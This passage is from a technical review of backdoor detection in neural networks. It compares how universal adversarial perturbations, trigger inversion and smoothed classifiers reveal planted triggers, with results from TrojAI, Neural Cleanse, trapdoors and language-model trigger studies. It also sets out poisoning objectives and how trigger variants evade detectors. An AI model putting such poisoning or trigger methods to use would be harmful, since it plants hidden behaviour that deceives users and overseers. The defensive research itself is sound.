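The way Huster and Ekwedike ran PGD probably helped their attacks reach the target class. Abad and colleagues found that untargeted PGD rarely reached the target class of their model, and warn that this doesn't show the backdoor is absent. *TOP* also uses untargeted attacks, but on Fashion-MNIST it ran each one from 50 random starting points and kept the perturbation with the highest loss. A steep path through the backdoor is likely to give a very high loss, so the attack needs to find it in only one of the 50 runs. The attack also favoured changes to a few pixels, which suited three of the four triggers.

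Each figure in the table comes from a single network. In a test with 20 clean and 20 poisoned networks, the fool concentration gave an AUC of 0.962. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5.

### Results from the TrojAI programme

Huster and Ekwedike also used models from TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA. In each round, participants receive clean and backdoored networks and try to tell which are which. The networks in the first three rounds classified artificial traffic signs. The triggers were coloured polygons, and the second and third rounds also used Instagram-style filters that change the whole picture.

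Filter triggers change many pixels by large amounts, so limiting the norm of the change isn't much use. For these triggers, the researchers searched for a small convolutional filter that changed the label, and limited the filter's weights instead of the change to the image. They combined the fool concentrations from attacks of many strengths in a simple classifier, which they calibrated on some of the programme's training models.

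| Round | Polygon triggers, AUC | Filter triggers, AUC | Both, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | none in this round | none in this round |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The effect is clear in these larger collections, but it separates the two groups less well than on Fashion-MNIST, where the separation was almost perfect. Rounds 2 and 3 included 22 network architectures, which probably makes it harder to define a normal fool concentration. When the researchers calibrated the detector on one round and tested it on another, the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.88.

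The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes the finding as perturbations transferring more easily between images in poisoned models than in clean ones. This wording fits the evidence well, because *TOP* compares poisoned models only with clean ones, and its concentration measure uses the most common destination class without checking whether it is the attacker's target.

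### Comparing universal and single-image perturbations

If a backdoor gives every image the same shortcut, a perturbation computed for one image and one computed for all images should have similar effects inside the network. *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; not the Neural Cleanse team) presents a detector based on this idea.

One method computes two kinds of perturbation for each class k, both with a penalty on the size of the mask. The universal perturbation must change the label of every image outside class k to any wrong label but leave the labels of images in class k unchanged, as a trigger for class k does. The per-image perturbation must move a single image into class k. The method then uses cosine similarity to compare the network's features for the two altered versions of that image.

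In one example, the similarities for the target class cluster near 1. For the other classes of the same model, and for all classes of a clean model, they spread widely around 0. The design therefore includes both baselines needed to support a claim about the target class.

However, like the feature distances measured by Niu and colleagues, the similarity may largely reflect the labels. When k is the target class, both perturbations probably lead to k. When k is another class, the single-image perturbation still leads to k, but the universal one can lead elsewhere, so the features would differ simply because the labels do. The test may mainly measure whether the easiest universal perturbation that leaves predictions for class-k images unchanged also leads other images to k. That would still be useful evidence for sharing, but it wouldn't show that the two perturbations use the same neurons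 in earlier layers.

With a threshold of 0.7 on the median similarity, the detector identified 82 of 85 backdoored networks and cleared 84 of 85 clean ones. Neural Cleanse identified 48 of the same backdoored networks and cleared 54 of the clean ones. The networks covered small photographs, traffic signs and a nine-class version of ImageNet. The defender needed only two clean images per class for the traffic signs and five for the other collections.

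Weaker backdoors were harder to detect. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the poisoned share of the training data from 10 to 0.5 percent, the average attack success rate fell from 99 to 30 percent and the detector's AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.82. The shortcut explanation predicts this, since a trigger that fails on most images is no longer a universal perturbation.

### Size and success together

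A perturbation's size doesn't mean much without its success rate, or the reverse. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) combines the two in a measure called attack difficulty, which is the L1 norm of the perturbation divided by the share of images it fools. A perturbation of size 1,000 that fools 80 percent of images and one of size 1,200 that fools 96 percent both have a difficulty of 1,250. The measure assumes that success grows in proportion to size, which is often wrong. In the three-image example above, a perturbation half as long as the final one fools no images.

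They expected perturbations to need less energy, their word for the L1 norm, to fool backdoored models than clean ones. Their detector, a neural network they trained on clean and backdoored models, doesn't test this in isolation, because its input includes images of each model's universal perturbations as well as the attack difficulty. It correctly classified 92.5 percent of 200 models from TrojAI's preliminary round and 92.0 percent of 1,000 models from the first round. Neural Cleanse achieved 67.5 and 74.0 percent.

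Leaving out the attack difficulty lowered the detector's accuracy in the preliminary round from 92.5 to 85.0 percent, so it could achieve most of its success from the appearance of the perturbations alone. This shows that universal perturbations differ between clean and backdoored models, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are smaller in backdoored models.

To find the target class, Zhang and colleagues attacked each class in a model with the fast gradient sign method, which is essentially PGD with a single step, and compared the results. In their example, the attack difficulty identified the target class, but the L1 norm alone did not. This doesn't contradict the results of Neural Cleanse, which searches for small perturbations. A single sign step changes almost every pixel by the same amount, so the L1 norm will be nearly equal for all classes unless the step size varies. Dividing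 the norm by the success rate then amounts to ranking the classes by how many images the step moves into them.

This ranking identified the target class with 91.7 to 98.8 percent accuracy when the researchers also correctly specified whether the model had a backdoor, but with only 70.0 to 76.1 percent accuracy when they did not provide this information. An outlying class was evidently much more useful for finding the target in a model known to have a backdoor than for detecting whether a model had one.

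Fixing the size and comparing the success is a cleaner way to combine the two. *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) does this for versions of CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat". In this setting, the attacker leaves CLIP's image and text networks unchanged and puts the backdoor in a small added network that adjusts the texts to each picture.

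For each of 50 candidate labels, the defender searches for a single perturbation of at most 4 grey levels that makes the model assign that label to 1,000 unrelated pictures. The defender then measures how often the perturbation works on other pictures. According to Jindal and colleagues, the success rate is typically high for the backdoor's target and close to zero for other labels. An anomaly score that combines the success rate with the optimiser's loss correctly classified 47 of 50 models as backdoored or clean. Its AUC was 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse.

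The pictures came from outside the classes that the models had to recognise, so the shared perturbation doesn't depend on pictures that resemble the training data. But the defender had one advantage: for one of the four attacks, the attacker had optimised the trigger within the same limit of 4 levels that the defender searched. Neural Cleanse penalises the area of the mask, which is a poor match for faint triggers that cover the whole picture, so its near-random result is weak evidence of how it performs on patches.

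A threshold on the success rate can also flag classes that no attacker has targeted. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) uses such a threshold on face recognition models. It acknowledges that some flagged classes may reflect unintended biases, but counts them as false alarms.

### Starting trigger inversion from a universal perturbation

Neural Cleanse starts its search from a random pattern. Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, argue that this is a weakness because the search then mostly adjusts the mask and barely changes the pattern. They instead start from a targeted universal perturbation, which they build with the procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, except that each step must move the image into the class under test. An optimiser then reduces the mask while keeping the altered image similar to the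 original.

In one ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the resulting pattern had an L1 size of 4.49 for the target class and an average of 53.76 for the other nine. This compares classes within a single model, but averages over many models also allow a comparison with clean ones. For ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average size was 48.99 in 50 clean models, 9.83 in 50 models backdoored with a 2-by-2-pixel trigger, and 12.02 in 50 models backdoored with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. The difference is too large and consistent to come from variation between training runs.

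The method in *Universal Soldier* flagged about 98 percent of the backdoored models. The total is 157 of 160 in the paper's conclusion, but its main tables add up to 171 of 175. The ImageNet tests included no clean models, so they show only that the target class stood out from the other classes.

The same experiments also help to show whether Neural Cleanse overestimates the distance to ordinary classes. Xu and colleagues ran both searches on the same kinds of model, in this case with a trigger of 2 by 2 pixels:

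| Images | Search | Average size in clean models | Average size in backdoored models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Neural Cleanse | 91.50 | 6.37 | 14.4 |
| Handwritten digits | Universal Soldier | 44.23 | 9.22 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Neural Cleanse | 51.59 | 8.72 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18) | Universal Soldier | 48.99 | 9.83 | 5.0 |
| Traffic signs | Neural Cleanse | 181.17 | 13.36 | 13.6 |
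| Traffic signs | Universal Soldier | 39.8 | 10.86 | 3.7 |

On traffic signs, starting the search from a universal perturbation reduced the average pattern size in clean models from 181 to about 40 but hardly changed it in backdoored models. Much of the gap that Neural Cleanse measured there may therefore come from its search, though the remaining gap is nearly fourfold. The comparison isn't exact, because the two searches may have ended with patterns that work on different shares of the images.

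The smaller gap led to detection errors on traffic signs. Universal Soldier wrongly flagged 3 of 15 clean models and missed 5 of 30 backdoored ones. Neural Cleanse also flagged 3 clean models but missed no backdoored ones. Xu and colleagues attribute Universal Soldier's errors to its use of only 300 images, fewer than ten per class.

The results for input-aware triggers are harder to interpret. Universal Soldier flagged all 15 models with this backdoor and identified the right class each time, while Neural Cleanse flagged none. But the recovered patterns averaged only 0.13 in size for Universal Soldier and 0.0 for Neural Cleanse. A pattern of size zero leaves an image unchanged, and one of size 0.13 changes it very little. Without the patterns' success rates, it isn't clear that they move images into the target class.

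Xu and colleagues also suggest computing the universal perturbation once and reusing it for models with a similar architecture. This shortcut could work, since universal perturbations often transfer between networks. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, one computed on VGG-19 fooled each of five other networks on more than half of the images. But a perturbation computed on one model can't contain information about a backdoor in another. If the method works with a reused starting point, the later optimisation must be finding the backdoor.

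### An exact minimum inside the network

One way to avoid doubts about the search is to measure a distance that has an exact solution. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, added the perturbation to the features just before the final layer instead of to the picture. They looked for the shortest vector s that moves the features of all clean images into class k at once. The final layer is linear, so the condition for every image x and every other class j is

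(w(k) − w(j))·(x + s) ≥ 0,

where x now stands for the image's features and w for the final layer's weights, with the constant terms left out. Finding the shortest s under such conditions is a convex problem, which has no false minima for the optimiser to get stuck in.

The main tests covered six backdoor attacks on each of three image datasets, always with the same target label. Each class's score is the number of standard deviations by which the length of its s lies above or below the average over all classes. A strongly negative score means an unusually short vector.

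| Score | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, lowest class | −1.48 | −1.52 | −2.45 |
| Backdoored models, target class | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −4.18 to −6.85 |
| Backdoored models, next-lowest class | −0.14 to −0.55 | −1.25 to −1.52 | −1.94 to −2.61 |

The target class had the shortest vector in all 18 backdoored models in the main tests. In the clean models, the same label was not among the two shortest. In further tests on CIFAR-10 with other target labels, the target's vector was generally shorter than those of the other classes. The scores on CIFAR-10 look less extreme only because a score among ten classes cannot go below −3 when the standard deviation is calculated over those ten. A score of −2.92 means that the other nine vectors differ little in length compared with the gap between them and the target's vector.

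WaNet and the input-aware attack had the two lowest scores on all three datasets. Neither attack uses a fixed pixel perturbation as its trigger, but both evidently produce a backdoor that a single vector can exploit in the network's feature space. This helps explain why a method designed for shared perturbations might detect them.

The result doesn't establish closeness in pixels, because a short vector in feature space may correspond to a large change in the image, or to no possible image at all. The scores are also relative to the other classes in the same model, so they show that the target class became unusual after poisoning, but not whether its own vector became shorter or the others became longer. Each collection has only one clean model, so variation between clean models is unknown, although accidental outliers would be very unlikely to fall on the chosen target in all 18 cases.

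### Adding a universal perturbation to incoming pictures

Xue, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations*, used a universal perturbation to inspect images instead of models. The defender computes the perturbation using the suspect model and 300 clean images, then adds it to each incoming image. The defender treats the image as clean if its label changes, and otherwise assumes that a trigger is keeping the label fixed.

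The method caught 99.63 percent of triggered pictures on Fashion-MNIST, 99.76 percent on CIFAR-10 and 99.91 percent on traffic signs. It passed 90.66, 89.82 and 98.85 percent of clean pictures, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, it would reject about one clean picture in ten.

Perturbations computed separately for each picture did worse than universal ones, with detection rates as low as 65 percent. Xue and colleagues explain that an attack on a triggered picture is optimized to move it out of the target class, which weakens the trigger. A universal perturbation computed from clean images is not optimized to do that.

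The error rates on clean pictures suggest that the universal perturbation may send nearly every picture to one class. Pictures that already belong to that class would then keep their label. In a collection with ten equally large classes, these make up 10 percent, which is close to the 9.3 and 10.2 percent that the method wrongly rejected. With 43 classes, the share should be much smaller, and so was the error rate. Alternatively, the perturbation might fail on about a tenth of the pictures, which would be normal for a universal perturbation.

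Even if the perturbation does lead to one class, that class could be one of the dominant labels that universal perturbations also tend to produce in clean networks, rather than the backdoor's target. Xue and colleagues don't report the labels that the altered pictures received or compare their results with clean models. Their results are good evidence that triggered pictures keep their label under a perturbation that changes the labels of most other pictures, but they don't show whether that perturbation uses the backdoor.

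## How much of the trigger can be recovered

A perturbation that sends most pictures to the target class does the same job as the trigger, but it may look nothing like it. Researchers speak of recovering or reconstructing a trigger in three different senses:

| Sense | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Effect | The share of clean pictures that the pattern sends to the target class |
| Appearance | The colours, shape and position of the pattern |
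| Internal features | The neurons that the pattern activates, or the direction in which it moves the network's features |

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define recovery purely by effect. A pattern counts as a recovery if it sends at least a stated share of pictures from other classes to the target class. With a threshold of 90 percent, a pattern that works on 92 percent counts even if it has no pixel in common with the trigger. This is the easiest kind of recovery to achieve, because a search can optimise a pattern's effect directly but cannot optimise its likeness to a trigger the searcher has never seen.

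### Working triggers made without the original

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter worked with poisoned classifiers and some test images, but did not have the triggers or the training data. They computed adversarial examples for a smoothed copy of each classifier and made small patches from regions of those examples that a person found suspicious.

An ordinary network's score rises and falls steeply with tiny changes in the pixels, so its gradient looks like noise to a person. A smoothed classifier averages its predictions over many copies of a picture, each with different random noise added. The fluctuations differ from copy to copy and largely cancel out, while a steady response to a coloured patch remains. Suppose that the score's slope for a background pixel is +1 or −1 at random in each of 16 copies, and its slope for a pixel in the trigger's area is +0.5 in all of them. After averaging, the background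 pixel's slope will typically be about 0.25 in size and the trigger pixel's will still be 0.5, so the trigger pixel's slope goes from half the size of the background pixel's to about twice its size.

The classifiers had not learned to handle noisy pictures, so the researchers first passed the pictures through a denoiser, a network that removes noise. The main experiments used ImageNet photographs and a coloured trigger of 30 by 30 pixels. The attacks were BadNets and two methods that leave correct labels on the poisoned pictures, HTBA and CLBD.

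| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Best alternative patch | MESA | Random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2 | 91.60% | 98.80% | 65.29% | 20.39% |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.60% | 89.20% | 43.60% | 11.02% |
| HTBA, 2 | 94.00% | 99.80% | 54.92% | 14.93% |
| HTBA, 5 | 74.55% | 82.30% | 50.29% | 14.32% |
| CLBD, 2 | 90.00% | 93.80% | 35.90% | 8.23% |
| CLBD, 5 | 58.95% | 67.90% | 40.05% | 18.02% |

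*Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (Qiao, Yang and Li, 2019) presents MESA, an automatic method that models a whole distribution of working triggers. The random crops came from the same adversarial examples, but no person chose the region.

The alternative patches were the same size as the trigger, so their success doesn't come from covering more of the picture. But according to the workshop version of the paper, these figures are the highest among the patches shown. In the five-class BadNets model, the four patches succeeded on 66.45, 75.90, 85.80 and 89.20 percent of pictures, compared with 72.60 percent for the trigger. A typical patch was therefore about as good as the trigger, and some were better.

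A conspicuous patch might confuse any network, so clean classifiers are needed as a baseline. In one clean ImageNet classifier, two patches made in the same way caused errors on only 1.84 and 8.04 percent of pictures.

A user study repeated the comparison with people who didn't know the method. Fifteen participants with basic knowledge of machine learning, in three groups of five, judged whether TrojAI classifiers were poisoned. Those who saw smoothed adversarial examples were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for those who saw ordinary ones and 52 percent for those who saw heat maps of the important parts of clean pictures. Patches that participants made from smoothed examples worked on 97 percent of pictures in poisoned classifiers and 6 percent in clean ones, while patches made from ordinary examples still worked on 80 percent in poisoned classifiers. Ordinary examples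 evidently contain much of the same information, and smoothing makes it easier for people to see.

### Recovery from a single picture

A later method, SmoothInv, doesn't need a person to choose a region. Sun and Kolter introduced it in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023). It uses a smoothed copy of the network to compute one perturbation of limited L2 size for one clean picture, then adds that perturbation to other pictures. They tested it on four networks and averaged the results over ten starting pictures.

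| Planted trigger | Success of the trigger | Neural Cleanse with one picture | Same search without smoothing | SmoothInv without a denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polygon, 1,126 pixels | 100% | 12.20% | 36.00% | 88.00% |
| Square, 900 pixels | 54.00% | 16.00% | 54.00% | 88.20% |
| Pattern of nine pixels | 99.29% | 0.00% | 84.08% | 99.50% |
| Single pixel | 79.73% | 0.00% | 84.89% | 99.53% |

The poor results for Neural Cleanse are unsurprising, because it searched for the smallest pattern that works on one picture, and such a pattern need not work on others. SmoothInv also had some advantages. Its reported result for each starting picture was the best from eight combinations of noise level and perturbation limit. The limits were 5 and 10, while the single-pixel trigger has an average L2 size of 1.04, so a recovered perturbation could easily be larger than that trigger. The polygon trigger's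 average size is 47.51, so the perturbation recovered for it achieved 88 percent success at about a fifth of the trigger's size or less.

Perturbations computed for classes without a backdoor barely worked on other pictures, unlike those computed for the target class, and this difference correctly identified the target class in all four networks. However, the experiment included no clean networks, so it lacks one of the two baselines needed for a claim about sharing.

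SmoothInv worked better without a denoiser, whereas Sun, Agarwal and Kolter saw no clear pattern when they left theirs out. Sun and Kolter tried noise levels as low as 0.12 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, while the earlier experiments used 1.00, which may account for the difference. A denoiser can also remove the trigger along with the noise. A planted trigger that was itself a small patch of random noise stopped working completely behind the denoiser. Without the denoiser, the recovered perturbations worked on 65 or 91 percent of pictures, depending on how large they were allowed to be.

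### Colour, shape and position

Colour is often the clearest sign of the original trigger. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter examined classifiers with differently coloured triggers and found that the coloured regions in smoothed adversarial examples mostly matched the trigger, except when it was random noise. SmoothInv produced green regions for the green polygon and small red, green and blue spots for the multicoloured square.

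The recovered position depends on how the attacker placed the trigger in training. The nine-pixel and single-pixel triggers were always in the top left, and SmoothInv's patterns appeared there even when the starting picture was plain black or white. The attacker placed the square at random positions, and the recovered spots varied in position too.

A comparison with clean networks strengthens the evidence about position. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) covers encoders, which turn pictures into features without assigning labels. When the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, the patterns recovered from backdoored encoders gathered towards that corner. Patterns from clean encoders used far more pixels and spread over the whole picture.

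A patch can work as well as the trigger without looking like it. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter trained a classifier to tell pandas from aeroplanes, with a black and white trigger whose colours also occur in pandas. Two noisy patches that looked completely different from the trigger worked on 88.60 and 83.00 percent of pictures, compared with 75.80 percent for the trigger.

In language models, the trigger is often a phrase, so researchers can compare the wording of a recovered phrase with that of the real trigger. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition, participants knew which strings an attacker had trained the models to produce and had to find the phrases that triggered those strings. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), finding phrases that produced the strings almost every time was relatively easy. But the best entries scored about 0.16 for similarity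 to the real triggers, which is within the 0.14 to 0.17 range for randomly sampled sentences.

Newer methods do better, so the failure in 2023 probably came more from the searches than from a lack of information in the models. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reports much more faithful recovery than older methods, especially for the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines the weights instead of searching for a phrase with the right effect. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", its method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens, an exact match for one of the trigger's four tokens.

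### The same neurons

Wang and colleagues' lists of important neurons overlapped strongly in most BadNets networks and hardly at all in the two Trojan networks. Wang and colleagues also tested the likeness more directly, with a filter that rejects a picture if it strongly activates the neurons associated with the recovered pattern. When the filter wrongly rejected 5 percent of clean pictures, it missed less than 1.63 percent of pictures with the original trigger in the BadNets networks, and 4.3 and 28.5 percent in the two Trojan networks.

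The recovered pattern was therefore a useful guide to the trigger's internal effect, even where it looked different from the trigger. But part of the match between their effects may only reflect that both lead to the same label, as with other measurements close to the output.

Abad and colleagues point out that a targeted attack can make a model classify a cat as a dog through either the backdoor or ordinary features of dogs. They therefore steered their attack in the direction that the trigger moves the model's internal features. After a repair method called NAD reduced the trigger's success rate to between 7 and 10 percent, newly computed perturbations still succeeded on 63 to 85 percent of pictures. They conclude that the repair left the backdoor in place.

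That conclusion needs a baseline from a network without a backdoor. The attack computed a separate perturbation for each picture and could change every pixel by up to 32 levels, which is usually enough to make an ordinary network predict a chosen class.

### Why the match is partial

Wang and colleagues attributed the mismatch to inexact learning of the trigger and to the penalty on size. If the trigger is a white square of 16 pixels in one corner, every stamped picture has all 16 white pixels, and hardly any clean picture has even half of them. So a network that responds to any eight of these pixels fits the training data as well as one that requires all 16.

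If any eight pixels of a 16-pixel trigger are enough to activate the backdoor, a search for the smallest pattern will keep only eight, and there are 12,870 ways to choose them. The pattern it finds can be optimal and still lack half of the trigger.

*Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the recovered trigger also depends on the optimisation method. Neural Cleanse multiplies a mask by a pattern and adjusts both at once, which creates many local minima. It also tends to leave faint changes all over the picture. Tao and colleagues instead optimise the pixel changes directly, using a function that favours either leaving a pixel unchanged or changing it a lot.

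Neural Cleanse and the new method both searched for a pattern that makes a clean CIFAR-10 network classify planes as dogs. Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels and succeeded on 66 percent of pictures, while the new method changed 39 pixels and succeeded on 83 percent. The faint changes in the Neural Cleanse pattern contributed to its effect, which fell quickly when the pattern was cut to fewer than about 150 pixels, so the two optimisers had found different solutions for the same network.

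For two TrojAI models with planted polygons, the new method reduced the recovered patterns from 381 to 86 pixels and from 616 to 351 pixels. Smaller patterns make a backdoor easier to detect, but they aren't necessarily closer to the trigger. A search that finds smaller patterns may do so by discarding more of the polygon.

The WaNet results show even more clearly that a recovered pattern can have the trigger's effect without looking like it. A warp has no fixed pixels to recover, but Tao and colleagues still found small patterns that led to the target class. Their method gave four backdoored models anomaly indices between 2.25 and 3.15, above the threshold of 2, while Neural Cleanse gave indices between 1.03 and 1.74. They suggest that the models learned low-level features, such as curly lines, during poisoning. If so, a search can recover a feature the network learned from the trigger even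 though the attacker didn't design it.

The recovered pattern can also include ordinary features of a class. Sun and Kolter describe the trigger as an extra feature of the target class, in addition to the features of its clean images, and a search for a perturbation toward that class can use any of them. In one TrojAI classifier, the adversarial examples with clear trigger-like patterns were all classified as the target class. Some other examples contained dense black regions, which Sun, Agarwal and Kolter attribute to the features of another class. Those regions didn't work as triggers, so even a conspicuous pattern has to be tested before it can be counted as part of a backdoor.

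The problem is worse when an attacker hides the trigger among the features of the original picture. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), an imprecise search may then recover those features instead. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* reports that trigger inversion succeeded in more than half of the programme's rounds, but that it can work poorly when a trigger resembles harmless patterns or when several triggers share a target class.

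### How wide the set of working patterns is

Recovering one pattern reveals little about how many others would work, so *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) ran 50 searches from different starting points on each backdoored model. The working patches usually formed four to six clusters, and only some resembled the trigger. Across ten models, the root mean squared error between the trigger and the closest patch averaged 0.17 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. The error between two patches of independent, uniformly random colours would be about 0.41. So the closest patch was clearly related to the trigger, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which patch is closest.

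Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, studied the same question from the attacker's side. They poisoned networks with a single trigger and then tested variants that the networks had never seen in training. Most of the variants came from a subspace around the trigger, which means that they differed from it only by mixtures of a limited number of patterns. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 1 percent of the training data poisoned:

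| Patterns tested | Average success |
|---|---|
| Trigger used in training | 99.5% |
| Variants from a trained generator | 97.1% |
| Random variants, screened by their internal features | 93.5% |
| Random variants, not screened | 75.0% |
| Random variants from outside the subspace | 10.1% |

(The 10.1 percent may simply be the tenth of CIFAR-10 pictures that already belong to the target class, although the paper's definition of success excludes them.)

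The set of working patterns is thus wide in some directions and narrow in others. Feng and colleagues explain this with a margin in the network's feature space. If a change of length d in the features can alter each class's score by at most L·d, it can reduce the target's lead over another class by at most 2L·d. A target with a lead of γ therefore stays ahead after any change shorter than γ/(2L). Suppose L = 1 and the target leads by 8 at the average features of pictures with the training trigger, so the limit is 4. If those pictures' features all lie within 2.5 of the average, a variant that shifts them all by 1 keeps them within 3.5, but one that shifts them by 2 could move some as far as 4.5, beyond the limit.

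This condition is only sufficient, so a variant beyond the limit may still work. It concerns distance in feature space, which is why Feng and colleagues argue that pixel similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Their experiment supports "not sufficient" better than "not necessary", because the successful variants were all bounded changes to the original trigger.

They also optimised the training trigger to leave a wide margin. Unseen variants of this trigger succeeded on at least 90 percent of pictures on average in all 75 combinations of dataset, network and poisoning rate. Most of the other attacks they tested lost more of their success when the trigger changed. A plain white square may therefore have far fewer working variants.

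### Who can use a backdoor

If many patterns activate a backdoor, people other than its owner may be able to use it. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter argue that a poisoned classifier has no secret backdoor, because anyone with access to the model can find a working trigger. Outsiders can also attack clean networks, so the added danger of poisoning is that it makes such attacks easier. In the user study, patches worked on 97 percent of pictures with poisoning and 6 percent without it.

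This is good evidence for patch triggers when the outsider has the network's weights. In samples of 20 poisoned classifiers from each TrojAI round, the average success of the alternative patches fell from 98.76 percent in the preliminary round to 82.20 percent in the third, as the backdoors became more complex. The researchers left out filter triggers and say their method doesn't directly apply to warps or blended images.

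How much of the trigger can be recovered also depends on how the attacker installs the backdoor. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares poisoned networks with networks whose weights the attacker edited directly. Patterns reconstructed from adversarial examples worked as triggers about 97 percent of the time in the poisoned networks but about 19 percent of the time in the edited ones. Hwang and Seok note that an attacker can also train a network to ignore near copies of the trigger, and the signature-based backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues are designed to prevent outsiders from using them.

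An outsider who can't see the weights has to learn from the labels the network returns. Hwang and Seok built two sets of possible networks in which each network has exactly one working trigger. The outsider knows the full set and all the candidate triggers, but not which network is on the server. Triggers succeed equally often in both sets, and each query returns the various labels equally often across the set. With 24 possible networks, the outsider needs at most 4 queries in the easy set and 7 in the hard set. With 1,536 networks, the outsider needs at most 10 and 511. The gap comes entirely from the wrong labels that unsuccessful triggers produce. Each of these labels can rule out half of the main group of candidates in the easy set, but may rule out only one in the hard set.

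## Experiments that plant or remove a backdoor

If a backdoor's target class attracts adversarial perturbations, someone who plants a backdoor should be able to predict which class later attacks will tend to reach, and removing the backdoor should end the effect. Training a poisoned model to resist its own adversarial examples should also weaken the backdoor, provided that the backdoor and the adversarial examples rely on the same features. Researchers have tested these predictions, mostly while developing defences.

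### Backdoors planted as traps

In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) planted harmless backdoors, which they call trapdoors, in their own models. The model's owner picks a label to protect and trains the model to return that label whenever a picture contains a secret pattern. An attacker who later searches for a perturbation that produces the protected label should find one that imitates the pattern's effect, which the owner can recognise.

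The training is ordinary poisoning. For a protected label t and a pattern Δ, it minimises

ℓ(y, f(x)) + λ·ℓ(t, f(x + Δ))

over pictures x whose correct label y is not t. The first term rewards correct answers on clean pictures and the second rewards the answer t when the pattern is present. To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues used a square of random noise, 6 by 6 pixels, and mixed it into the picture at a strength of one tenth. The trapdoors worked on more than 97 percent of pictures.

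The owner then adds the pattern to many pictures, records the features just before the final layer and averages them to get the trapdoor's signature. At run time, the detector rejects any input whose features have a cosine similarity to the signature above a threshold. The owner sets the threshold using clean pictures. For a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is the similarity that 5 percent of clean pictures exceed.

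Shan and colleagues tried six attacks, including PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, all aimed at protected labels. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates across the six, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

| Pictures | One protected label | All labels protected | Clean accuracy: original model | Clean accuracy: all labels protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.0–100% | 94.1–100% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
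| Traffic signs | 93.8–100% | 95.6–98.3% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.4–100% | 94.0–100% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| YouTube Face | 96.8–100% | 94.8–100% | 99.4% | 98.8% |

In a control model without a trapdoor, adversarial examples did not clearly resemble pictures with the pattern more than clean pictures did. With no detector in use, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on both kinds of model, so the trapdoor mainly changed how the attacks reached the label.

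Two pictures can have similar features just before the final layer only because the model gives them the same label, which weakened several of the earlier comparisons. The version that protects all labels largely avoids this problem. Each class has its own trapdoor, and the detector compares a picture only with the signature of the class that the model assigned to it. The detector therefore compares a clean picture of a cat and an adversarial picture labeled "cat" with the same signature, yet it flags 5 percent of clean pictures and at least 94 percent of adversarial ones. On traffic signs, signatures from any layer after the first two also gave detection rates above 96 percent.

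The adversarial inputs match the trapdoored inputs more in their features than in their pixels. Four of the attacks could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, while a trapdoor at a strength of one tenth can change it by up to about 25, so these attacks often could not have reproduced the full pattern.

On traffic signs, detection failed with fewer than about 3 trapdoored images per 100 clean ones, because the model didn't learn the trapdoor. This result is good evidence that a learned backdoor causes targeted attacks to use its features. It doesn't show that untargeted attacks would lead to the protected class, because the attacker had already chosen the target label.

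### What the trapdoor theorem proves

Shan and colleagues also prove a theorem about trapdoors that work with a probability of at least 1 − μ. If an altered picture has nearly the same features as one with the trapdoor, it also reaches the protected label with at least that probability. When the attacker's pictures come from a different distribution, the bound becomes 1 − (μ + ρ), where ρ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For example, if μ = 0.03 and ρ = 0.05, the probability is at least 92 percent.

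The theorem shows that an attack can succeed by imitating the trapdoor, but not that attacks will imitate it. Shan and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiments to show that attacks do. Their proof also assumes that the main gradient at a clean picture x points towards x + Δ, the same picture with the trapdoor added. But the model's output at x + Δ doesn't determine the gradient at x, which may point elsewhere even when the trapdoor works.

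### Removing the trapdoor

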